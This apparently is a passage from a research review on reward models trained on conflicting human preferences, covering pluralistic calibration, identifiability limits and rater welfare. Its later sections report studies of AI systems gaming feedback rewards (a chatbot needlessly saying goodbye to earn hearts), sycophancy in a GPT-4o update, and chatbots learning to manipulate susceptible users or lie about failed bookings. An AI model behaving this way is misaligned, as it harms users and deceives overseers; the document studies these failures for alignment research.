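Reward models can also ignore the context they are given. The researchers told several models that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed these instructions would agree with people's ordinary preferences close to zero percent of the time. UltraRM still agreed 72 percent of the time, and the researchers' own model, trained on pairs where the context reverses the preference, agreed 52 percent of the time.

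### Matching the split of opinion

Some datasets contain several votes on each pair of responses but don't record who cast them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case, which learns a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that rank one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 20 percent of raters prefer the response about the Pell Grant, functions with a combined weight of 0.2 should rank it higher.

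The calibration error ε is the average squared difference between the two shares. Halpern and colleagues proved that a set of order 1/ε reward models is enough to achieve error ε, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one in steps. They fit the first reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the first model's errors, and recalculate the weights after each addition.

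They tried this on four datasets, with up to eight reward models built from Llama-3-8B. Sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve by picking one response in each pair, and the gains leveled off at about six models. That limit is easy to beat when opinion is divided, because predicting an even split on every pair would also beat it whenever the average majority is below 75 percent, as it is in MultiPref (63 percent) and HelpSteer2 (74 percent). The result for Reddit summaries, where the average majority is 84 percent, is better evidence that the models learned something about people's disagreements.

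A calibrated set also doesn't determine which response a user gets. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing her a response for each reward function, letting her pick the function that suits her, or choosing a function at random according to the weights. Random choice preserves variety but doesn't fit responses to people. A low-income student would hear about the grant only 20 percent of the time, as she would under a random dictatorship.

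### Tests with real people

Much of the evidence for personal reward models comes from simulated users, who differ in exactly the ways the experimenters chose. Results with real people are less encouraging. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a model much like Barreto and colleagues', but split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero shows how much they contribute.

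They used 200 English-speaking raters from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Their model predicted about 67 percent of new choices correctly, 3 percentage points more than the reward model they started from. All of that gain came from the shared part. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, even though these raters had supplied far more data than most users would. For new users with five comparisons each, adding a personal deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The deviations didn't help on the PRISM dataset either.

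The method does find personal preferences when they take the form it was designed to detect. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. They could not reproduce the higher accuracy reported for LoRe, an earlier method of this kind. LoRe's developers told them that a bug in the released code had affected the reported numbers.

This doesn't prove that people's preferences are nearly the same. Eldagla and colleagues took their description of each response from an existing pooled reward model, and such models may have discarded the relevant features, as Barreto and colleagues' experiment suggests. Their measure also averages over all prompts, so it could miss a strong disagreement about a topic that rarely comes up, such as financial aid.

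In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whole chatbots instead of reward models. They invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after they first rated responses. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which. These were an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one with a description of the participant in its prompt, the Llama model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one fine-tuned on the same ratings with a learned representation of each person.

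Participants clearly preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but preferred the personal version to the pooled one only slightly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that people may be satisfied with pooled models only because they have nothing better to compare them with. These participants could compare the two, and their preference for the personal version was still slight. A two-year gap may have made their old ratings less useful, and a larger model might have learned more from them.

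Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation got the overall ranking of the models roughly right, but it predicted individual judgments much less well than is possible given how consistent people are with themselves. A personal reward model has to predict those individual judgments, so success with simulated users is weak evidence that it will work for real ones.

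### A guarantee for every group at once

Sometimes developers already know something relevant about a user, such as her age or profession. They could train a separate policy for each group, but people belong to several groups and can receive only one response. Covering every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, most of them trained on very little data.

Brodkey and colleagues solve this problem for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. Their method keeps a separate mix of responses for each group and gives each user a weighted average of the mixes for her groups. After a user compares two responses, the method updates the mixes and weights of all her groups, giving more weight to groups whose mixes do well.

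They proved that, with enough data, no fixed mix within the KL limit wins appreciably more than half of its comparisons with the learned policy in any group. This holds for every group at once, even when groups overlap. The amount of data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but a group half as large needs about twice as many comparisons overall. If raters follow a Bradley–Terry model, the distortion within each group is also at most D(β), the bound that Nash learning achieves for the population as a whole.

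No better guarantee is possible in the worst case, because the groups may be unrelated to what people want. When they are related, the guarantee is much stronger. Let s be the average utility that a group's members lose by getting the group's best fixed mix of responses instead of their own favorites. With unlimited data, the group's average utility is within (D(β) − 1) · s of what its best fixed mix would give. If β is 4.60 and s is 0.05, the gap is at most 0.067. In the college example, everyone in an income group has the same favorite response, so s is zero when there is no KL limit, and grouping users by income would give each group what it wants.

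In the coffee study, the measured distortion for the worst-served group fell from 1.28 with Nash learning to 1.08 with this method. In the study of answers about the sky, it fell from 1.36 to 1.07. The method made these large improvements using coarse information about people, but its guarantee covers group averages, so individual members can still be worse off. Even a group's average utility can fall below its level under the reference policy, as it can with Nash learning.

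### Offering several responses

A chatbot that doesn't know which answer a user wants could show her several and let her choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how well a set of k responses can do against any rival that offers only one. The set wins if the user likes at least one of its responses as much as the rival's.

The best win rate that a policy can guarantee with k responses is k/(k + 1), which is 50 percent for one response, 67 percent for two and 83 percent for five. Independent draws can't guarantee more because the rival might draw its response from the same policy. If there are no ties, each of the k + 1 responses is then equally likely to be the user's favorite, so the rival wins one time in k + 1.

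Cai and Zheng find the optimal policy through a game with k + 1 players, in which a player's payoff is the chance that its response beats all the others. With two players, this is Nash learning. Training a policy to give one response and then drawing several from it doesn't work. If 51 percent of users prefer one answer, Nash learning without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives that answer, so ten draws produce ten copies of it. A policy that gives the other answer still wins 49 percent of the time.

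The guarantee is weaker for small minorities. A college chatbot that never mentions the Pell Grant wins 80 percent of comparisons against one that always does, which is enough to meet the guarantee for sets of up to four responses. With five responses, only one set in six has to mention the grant. With 20, about three-quarters of the sets have to, but few people want to read that many answers.

When the user chooses, developers don't have to infer or store anything about her. This works well for drafts of a poem, but less well when she can't tell which answer is correct.

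### Privacy, common standards and hackable personal rewards

Developers may be unable to learn the context, or may have no right to it. A student may not want a chatbot to know her family's income, and leaving income out of the data doesn't necessarily protect her, because a model may infer it from her preferences. Gârbacea says developers should collect as little as possible and let users see, correct and delete what a model has learned about them. Asking users openly may be better still, since participants in a survey by Kirk and colleagues viewed methods that ask people for their preferences more favorably than methods that infer them from demographics or chat history.

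Fitting responses to the user also doesn't help the other people those responses affect. A model that knows exactly what a would-be poisoner wants should still refuse. Gârbacea would therefore allow personalization of tone, format and level of detail, require safeguards on value-laden topics, and keep common standards for factual accuracy and harm to others. This division seems sensible, but people will still disagree about whose judgment should set the common standards.

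Truth needs similar protection, because people sometimes prefer answers that flatter them or confirm what they believe. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning on people's ratings made models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and that people rewarded these traits in short conversations. Such training can also teach a model to single out the users easiest to manipulate. A set of shared reward functions limits how closely a model can tailor itself to one person, which is partly why Halpern and colleagues keep their set small.

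The most serious technical objection is that a personal reward model is only another proxy. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt reward models quickly to new users, warns that reward hacking may be worse with personal rewards because they rest on limited and narrow feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their survey that a reward model also has to be reliable on the responses that optimization leads to, so predicting a user's past choices isn't enough. A personal model relies less on other raters' comparisons, which can correct mistakes that come from one person's data, so a policy trained hard against it could end up worse for that person, by her own standard, than one trained on the pooled data.

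The usual remedy is to keep each personal reward close to the shared one until there is enough evidence to move it. This protects users from reward models fitted to only a few choices, but a new user then gets roughly the pooled answer. For a low-income student, that answer leaves out the Pell Grant. The chatbot could avoid this by asking whether she expects to need financial aid.

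## What comparison data can reveal about the raters

Developers usually can't question the raters behind an existing dataset, so they have to work out what those raters wanted from the choices on record. If the true reward is the raters' average utility, developers need to know at least which of two responses has the higher average. They need to know who gains and who loses from a policy change if each rater has her own true reward.

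### What anonymous comparisons leave open

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons from anonymous raters don't always reveal which response is better on average. Their proof uses two populations in which response a is worth 0 to everyone and raters always choose the response they prefer.

| | Value of b to half the raters | Value of b to the other half | Average value of b |
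|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Response b wins exactly half of its comparisons in both populations, so the data are the same. A training method that always gives the same answer for the same data must rank the two responses the same way for both populations. That ranking is wrong for the second population if it puts b first, and wrong for the first population if it doesn't.

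Recording who made each choice wouldn't help here, because a rater who values b at 3 makes the same choices as one who values it at 1.

Partly random choices reveal more about how much people care, but the average gain can still be impossible to recover from anonymous data. Suppose raters follow a Bradley–Terry model, 10 percent of them gain 4 from response b, and the other 90 percent lose 0.215. The average gain is about 0.21, but b wins 50 percent of its comparisons. If we reverse every gain and loss, the average becomes about −0.21 and the win rate is still 50 percent. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound on distortion relies on a population of this kind.

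Shirali and colleagues extended the impossibility result to every model in which the chance of choosing a response varies continuously with the difference in reward. One of their proofs uses populations in which most raters are indifferent. If 1 percent of raters gain 100 from a response and the rest are indifferent, the average gain is 1 and the response wins 50.5 percent of the time. If the 1 percent lose 100 instead, it wins 49.5 percent of the time. As the group that cares shrinks and its preferences strengthen in proportion, the average stays at 1 or −1 while both win rates approach 50 percent. With a fixed number of comparisons, no method can beat guessing by any fixed margin at telling the two cases apart for all such populations, because the raters' choices become almost indistinguishable from coin flips.

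Anonymous comparisons show the win rate for every pair, which is enough for the Borda count and the Copeland rule, but they don't show how many raters like a response best. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two raters and three responses. In one version, the first rater ranks the responses b, a, c and the second ranks them c, a, b. In the other, the rankings are a, b, c and c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly in both versions, but response a is both raters' second choice in the first version, and one rater's favorite and the other's least favorite in the second.

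This is also a problem for DPL. When raters split evenly on every pair, a DPL model can fit the data perfectly by giving all three responses the same distribution, whether that distribution is narrow or wide.

### Who gains and who loses

The share of raters made worse off by training is even harder to learn than average utility. Suppose responses A and B are each worth 1 to half the raters and 0 to the rest, and training switches a policy from always giving A to always giving B. Nobody loses anything if the same half likes both responses, but half the raters lose 1 if opposite halves like them. Average utility stays at 0.5 in both cases, so we couldn't distinguish them even with a perfect estimate of the average.

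Anonymous comparisons split 50–50 in both cases. The distribution of scores for each response is also the same, with half the raters at 1 and half at 0. Even a DPL model that learned both distributions perfectly couldn't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in how each rater's score for A relates to her score for B.

We can separate the cases by asking each rater the same question twice. Assume a Bradley–Terry model with the utilities above. If the same half likes both responses, every rater is indifferent between them and repeats her earlier answer 50 percent of the time. If opposite halves like them, each rater chooses her favorite 73 percent of the time, so her two answers match with probability

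0.731² + 0.269² = 0.607,

or about 61 percent of the time. With 130 raters answering twice, a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect this difference about four times in five.

The calculation assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her first. Gölz and colleagues allow that a person's answers to a repeated question may be perfectly correlated, as they might be if she remembers what she said. An indifferent rater who repeats her answer to be consistent would look like someone with a firm preference, so developers need to space out the repeated questions.

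Asking the same rater different questions can also help. Suppose each rater compares A, and then B, with a response worth 0 to everyone. The two results match 55 percent of the time if the same half of the raters likes both A and B, and 50 percent of the time if one half likes A and the other likes B. Repeating the exact same question gives a stronger signal, but raters may remember their earlier answer.

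Two answers per rater still don't determine the share worse off. In one population, half the raters gain 1 from the switch and half lose 1. In another, a quarter gain 1.56, a quarter lose 1.56 and half are indifferent. In both, answers split 50–50 and a rater repeats her answer 61 percent of the time, but the share worse off is 50 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second. Even four answers per rater barely distinguish the populations, since all four match 29.1 percent of the time in the first and 29.7 percent in the second.

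Gölz and colleagues point out that we could recover each rater's utilities up to a constant if she repeated every comparison enough times independently. We could then tell who is worse off. But no rater would answer each question dozens of times, so developers have to combine a rater's answers to different questions, for example by assuming that she weights a fixed set of features the same way throughout. The estimated share of raters who are worse off then depends on that assumption as well as on the data.

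### Correcting the average with two answers per rater

For average utility, two answers from the same person can already improve the estimate. Shirali and colleagues start from an approximation to the win rate. Let Δ_u be the difference in reward between two responses for rater type u, and let Δ̄ be its average over types. Then

E_u[σ(Δ_u)] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ_u).

Standard training keeps only the first term, as if everyone had the average reward. The second term corrects for disagreement, but it requires the variance of Δ_u. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method that minimizes a sum of per-comparison losses can reliably estimate this variance from anonymous data. With unlimited data, such a sum depends on the raters only through the win rates.

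They therefore use pairs of comparisons by the same person. From these, they train a model to predict J₁, the chance that a random rater would choose the second response both times if she saw a pair twice, and J₂, the chance that she would choose it once and then switch. The variance is approximately

Var(Δ_u) ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(Δ̄)².

When half the raters like A and the other half like B, the true variance is 1 and the formula gives 0.85. When the same half likes both, the formula correctly gives 0. The training data can pair comparisons on different questions, but the model then has to extrapolate to pairs on the same question.

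Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of rater. The policy with the highest average reward favored two groups of responses, but direct preference optimization favored the compromise responses between them. The corrected version favored the same two groups as the best policy, and it came closer to that policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than their theory recommends.

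The correction is less useful when a minority has a great deal at stake. For a logistic curve, we can rewrite the approximation as

E_u[σ(Δ_u)] − ½ ≈ (σ(Δ̄) − ½) · (1 − σ′(Δ̄) · Var(Δ_u)).

As long as the last factor is positive, the correction enlarges the estimated gap between two responses but leaves the same response ahead. With many responses, enlarging some gaps more than others can change the ranking, which may be why the correction worked in the simulation. With only two, it can make the estimate less accurate. In the college example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 1.2 on average, but it wins only 42 percent of comparisons under a Bradley–Terry model, so the fitted gap is −0.34. The nearest corrected estimate is −0.55, which is even further from 1.2. The approximation assumes that people's rewards differ only moderately, but here one group gains 10 and the other loses 1, which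 is far outside that range.

### Asking every type of rater

Developers could collect much more data by asking a rater of every type about each pair of responses. Shirali and colleagues showed that if raters follow a Bradley–Terry model, this is enough to learn the policy with the highest average reward without training a reward model.

The method uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under a Bradley–Terry model, a rater's odds of choosing the second response are e^Δ, where Δ is her difference in reward. When n raters answer independently, their odds multiply:

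P(all choose the second) / P(all choose the first) = e^(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) = e^(n·Δ̄).

Unanimous votes therefore reveal the average, including how strongly people feel.

To apply this to the college chatbot, we can represent its users by four high-income students and one low-income student. Hearing about the grant has a gain of −1 for each high-income student and 10 for the low-income student, for a total of 6. All five should then choose the grant response e⁶, or about 403, times as often as all five reject it. The natural logarithm of 403, divided by 5, is about 1.2, the correct average gain.

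Because the five students rarely agree, developers would discard about 99.5 percent of the data. All five choose the grant response in about 0.5 percent of votes, and all five reject it about once in 77,000. The method also relies on high-income students choosing the grant response 27 percent of the time even though they like it less. If they never did, the five students would never agree and developers would have no data to learn from.

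Using the split votes too would be better, but Shirali and colleagues proved that direct training cannot do so reliably with more than three types. The theorem covers any loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. To be reliable, such a loss must lead to the right average gap whatever combination of individual gaps produces it. With more than three types, it can do this only if split votes have no effect on the policy.

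In a test with Llama-3-8B, the researchers simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Training on unanimous votes raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent of test pairs, and that of directly trained policies from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. But the researchers built the unanimous dataset by drawing new votes on each pair until all three types of rater agreed. The comparison leaves out the method's main cost, because real developers would also have to pay for the discarded votes.

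Developers can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type of rater. They can then average the models' outputs, relabel the comparisons according to the average, and train the policy on the new labels. Split votes are useful here because each vote is evidence about the reward of the type of rater who cast it. This method requires training and storing a model for every type.

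The separate models also show which types lose, while the unanimous votes show only the average. This is probably worth the extra expense for a developer who cares what share of people end up worse off, though she still has to know each rater's type. Shirali and colleagues note that types may be inferable from anonymous data, but only with additional assumptions.

### What a dataset has to record

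Liu, Shi and Sun argue that the main difficulty is deciding what to estimate, such as an average, a subgroup's utility or an individual's, and working out when sparse and conflicting comparisons can identify it. Developers need to choose what to estimate before they collect the data, because they can't add most of the necessary information afterward.

Two public datasets record much more than Anthropic's early comparisons did. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed participant profile. Community Alignment, released with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), covers raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

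| | Anthropic's dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Judgment recorded | Better of two responses | Score from 1 to 100 for each response | Best of four responses |
| Criteria or reasons | Helpfulness or harmlessness | Ratings of possible reasons, once per conversation | Written reasons for 44% of comparisons |

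Rater identifiers are the easiest information to add to comparison data, and they let researchers pair comparisons made by the same person. Anthropic's dataset lacks them, so researchers can't use it to apply the correction for disagreement or to train a separate reward model for each rater.

Measuring how opinion splits on a particular question also requires several people to judge the same responses. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same responses. But Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found some clusters of nearly identical prompts, including one in which seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within such clusters. Community Alignment includes both fixed prompts and prompts that the raters wrote, so it doesn't rely on such coincidences. An older dataset, DICES, also has several raters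 for each conversation, but it covers only safety.

Datasets that deliberately ask the same rater the same question twice are harder to find. PRISM contains some accidental repeats, which Ghafouri and colleagues used to study inconsistent ratings. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list overlap between raters as a main feature of Community Alignment, but they don't list repeated questions to the same rater. The overlap can show that a question divides people, but without repeats it is hard to tell how much of that division is random.

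Preference strength matters most for the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that fitting a model by least squares to numerical utilities instead of comparisons recovers average utility even with hidden context. Scores would distinguish the two populations in their impossibility proof, where b averages 1 in one and −1 in the other.

This works only if a score means the same thing to everyone. PRISM's participants rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale adds noise to each person's ratings and is harder to compare between people than a ranking. Two participants who like a response equally may score it 60 and 80.

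To calculate the share of people worse off, we need each person's scores for both responses, but the scales don't have to be comparable between people. PRISM has these scores because participants rated up to four responses to their opening prompt. We can therefore count how many people scored one model's response below another's, although each person judged answers to a different question.

Developers who record the criterion behind each comparison, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, can train a separate reward model for each criterion and decide openly how to combine the models. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that developers can't always record the criterion, since raters may interpret the same instructions differently.

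Asking raters for their reasons helps only partly. After each conversation, PRISM's participants rated how much qualities such as good writing had influenced their choice. These ratings correlated only weakly with what they had earlier said was important to them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may explain the mismatch. Whatever the cause, a developer could infer different criteria for the same person depending on whether they used the earlier survey or the later ratings.

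### Offering responses that differ

Comparison data can't reveal a preference if the responses don't differ in the relevant way, even with complete records about the raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this with 60 everyday prompts and about 15,000 people in five countries. For each prompt, they used language models to generate responses, selected some that reflected opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, and asked people to choose among them. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, all of them leaned toward secular values and self-expression.

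This limits what ordinary preference data can show, because developers usually draw the responses independently from one or more models. On average, only 15 percent of four-response sets drawn this way included a response that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses representing diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent. Community Alignment uses this method, called negatively correlated sampling.

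They also tested whether models could learn the missing preferences through training. They had a language model judge label responses to PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time, then fine-tuned models on those labels. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses expressed the value better than models without fine-tuning only about half the time, compared with around 70 to 90 percent of the time for models fine-tuned on the more varied responses. The same judge labeled the data and scored the results, so this doesn't show how well the models would satisfy real people, but it does show that the choice of responses strongly affected what the models learned.

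If developers pool the raters' choices, more varied responses may change the Borda ranking without bringing it closer to the average. The variety is most useful when the developers also know who made each choice. For the college chatbot, they would need some responses that mention the Pell Grant and some that don't, and a record of which students chose each kind.

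## Whether training on pooled preferences leaves raters worse off

If a dataset records who made each choice, researchers can estimate what each rater wants and check how she would fare under a trained policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this for 2,387 raters in the Community Alignment dataset, each with at least 20 responses. They found that pooled training leaves some raters worse off than if the chatbot had chosen between responses at random.

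### Estimating each rater's gain or loss

Wojtowicz and colleagues described the difference between any two responses with 15 interpretable features and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons. As in their theory of welfare floors, a rater's welfare is zero if a policy serves her no better or worse than a coin toss between the two responses.

They compared a policy that maximizes average utility, a policy trained on the pooled comparisons, and a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof. Some raters had negative welfare under all three. Because this happened even under the policy that maximizes average utility, some of the harm must come from conflict between raters and not from pooling. They plot how welfare is distributed but don't state what share of raters falls below zero.

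Welfare floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and the decrease grew as the floor rose toward zero. A few raters who would otherwise have fallen below the floor accounted for most of the decrease.

The researchers repeated the analysis with people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations and the trolley problems in Moral Machine, an online experiment about whose lives to save:

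| Dataset | Accuracy on a person's other choices | Average majority | Average gain lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 83% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 74.5% | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 79.5% | 76% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 71% | 41.8% |

The third column gives the average size of the majority on a question, according to the fitted preferences. The last column gives the random dictatorship's average gain in utility over the coin toss, as a percentage of the largest average gain any policy could achieve. Pooled training has the same effect as this random dictatorship if raters always choose what they prefer and all supply the same share of the labels on every question. Under those conditions, it would achieve 74 percent of the largest possible gain on Community Alignment. The average gain can therefore be well above zero while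 some raters lose.

The estimates for individual raters are fairly rough. Each Community Alignment rater's 15 weights were estimated from only about 57 comparisons. The fitted models for Moral Machine were so overconfident that their average log loss was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving both options even odds. Random errors tend to cancel in an average over thousands of raters, but they can make a rater who gains slightly appear to lose.

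Wojtowicz and colleagues also checked whether their results depend on assuming that utility is linear in the features. After they added squared terms, the new estimates of individual welfare on Community Alignment correlated at 0.79 with the old ones. This supports the general pattern, but some raters' estimates could still have changed sign. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal adjustments barely improved predictions on the same dataset, which is another reason to doubt the estimates for particular people.

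The coin toss also only approximates the reference policy. Choosing at random between two independent draws from the reference policy would be the same as drawing once. But Community Alignment's responses differ by design, so a coin toss between them gives people more varied answers than an ordinary chatbot would, and the choices probably involve sharper conflicts than most everyday questions.

### How harder optimization could change the result

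The pooled policy in this study is also less aggressive than a policy trained to maximize the pooled reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the pooled policy affects every rater as if it picked a random rater for each question and followed her choice. The proof uses the same condition as the Borda count theorem.

In the college example, this policy would mention the Pell Grant 20 percent of the time, as a random dictatorship would. Compared with a coin toss, each low-income user would lose 3 and each high-income user would gain 0.3.

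We can work out what harder training would do. When the reference policy is a coin toss between two responses, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β gives the first response with probability

σ((r₁ − r₂) / β).

Setting β to 1 gives the policy that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, and a smaller β trains the policy harder. At 0.5, the college chatbot would mention the grant only 6 percent of the time, and each low-income user would lose 4.4. At 0.1, it would almost never mention the grant, and each would lose 5.

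Harder training can also turn a gain into a loss. Suppose the higher-scoring answer leads by 3 points on one question and by 1 point on another. A rater gains 1 from the higher-scoring answer to the first question but loses 2 from the higher-scoring answer to the second. Her total gain over a coin toss depends on β:

| KL coefficient β | Chance of the higher-scoring answer, first question | Chance of the higher-scoring answer, second question | Rater's total gain |
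|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 62% | +0.07 |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | −0.50 |

Light optimization mostly changes the policy's answer to the first question, where one answer has a clearly higher pooled reward and the rater also prefers it. Once the policy nearly always gives that answer, further optimization mostly changes its answer to the second question, where she disagrees with the pooled reward. A study that tests only one level of optimization could therefore miss her loss.

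The model also leaves out reward hacking in the usual sense. The policy can only choose between two existing responses, so it can't find a new one that the reward model overrates.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* tests reward models without training a policy, so it doesn't fill this gap. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) programmed 60 simulated raters to prefer concise, detailed or technical responses. A reward model trained on the pooled preferences correctly predicted 56 percent of choices in the best-served group and about 40 percent in the worst-served one. Using separate models for clusters of similar comparisons raised overall accuracy from 47 to 68 percent.

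Pooling alone can't explain why the pooled model did worse than guessing overall. The model had 768 inputs and only about 730 training comparisons, so it may have fitted those comparisons too closely. The study also calls one group the majority, although each group had 20 raters. The study shows that one reward model can serve some groups badly, but it is very weak evidence about how often training harms real people.

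### What live tests show about individual users

Companies can test trained models on far more people than a research study can. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe such a test at Meta with two strengths of optimization. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a response, and they do this for about one response in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions:

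| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily optimized version exploited this by ending conversations unnecessarily. In one case, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

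The helpfulness score comes from a reward model fitted to paid raters' comparisons, so the same training increased approval from the users who give hearts but lowered the predicted approval of paid raters. This suggests that a policy can improve when judged by one group's pooled preferences while getting worse by another's.

The test can't show how many users were worse off. The 280 extra hearts per million responses could have come from a small group of enthusiastic users, and the largest increases were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet may have found the new version worse and left no reaction.

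Each user also used only one version, so the test can't compare how the same person felt about both. Suppose 60 percent of people in one group are satisfied with the old model and 70 percent of people in another group are satisfied with the new one. If everyone had tried both, the share going from satisfied to dissatisfied could have been anywhere from 0 to 30 percent. Testing more people would make the two averages more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

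OpenAI had a related problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. The model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

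OpenAI's automatic evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update a few days later.

This is strong evidence that aggregate approval can miss a serious problem, but we can learn little from it about individual users. OpenAI describes A/B tests that used aggregate ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but it doesn't report how many users preferred the older model. We also can't attribute the whole change to user feedback, because OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

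The episode also doesn't show that the update served a majority at a minority's expense. Most users may have made the same mistake, liking the flattery at first but ending up worse off for it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that a single default couldn't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. Giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction could help with the first problem but wouldn't remove the second.

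### When a model treats a few users differently

If a chatbot can tell users apart, training it on their feedback can teach it to behave badly with only a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while others preferred sound advice. Each conversation also included a short description of the user, which suggested that those who rewarded encouragement were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

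Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when those users weren't explicitly described as gullible.

Ordinary checks can miss this. If 2 percent of conversations contain harmful advice, a random sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of containing none. Williams and colleagues also found that the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

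Their attempts to prevent the behavior were only partly successful. Mixing in safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In a separate setting, a chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings. This filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

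The main weakness of this evidence is that the feedback was simulated. The researchers decided which users would reward harmful advice, and they acknowledge that one of their other settings was unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can produce if such users exist and the model can recognize them, but not how often this happens in practice.

The chatbot therapist harms susceptible users because it can identify them, whereas the college chatbot gives low-income students the wrong answer because it can't identify them. The susceptible users' ratings also go up, so a measure of the share of users left worse off that relied on those ratings would count them as better off.

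Training on paid raters' comparisons carries less of this risk. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. But when raters write their own prompts, as they did for Anthropic's dataset, the prompts can reveal something about them. A chatbot with memory of its users has even more information about them. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

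### Ratings that users may later regret

Later evidence from real users supports part of this concern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

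In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average in conversations with signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, and those users often expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then felt that the words weren't theirs.

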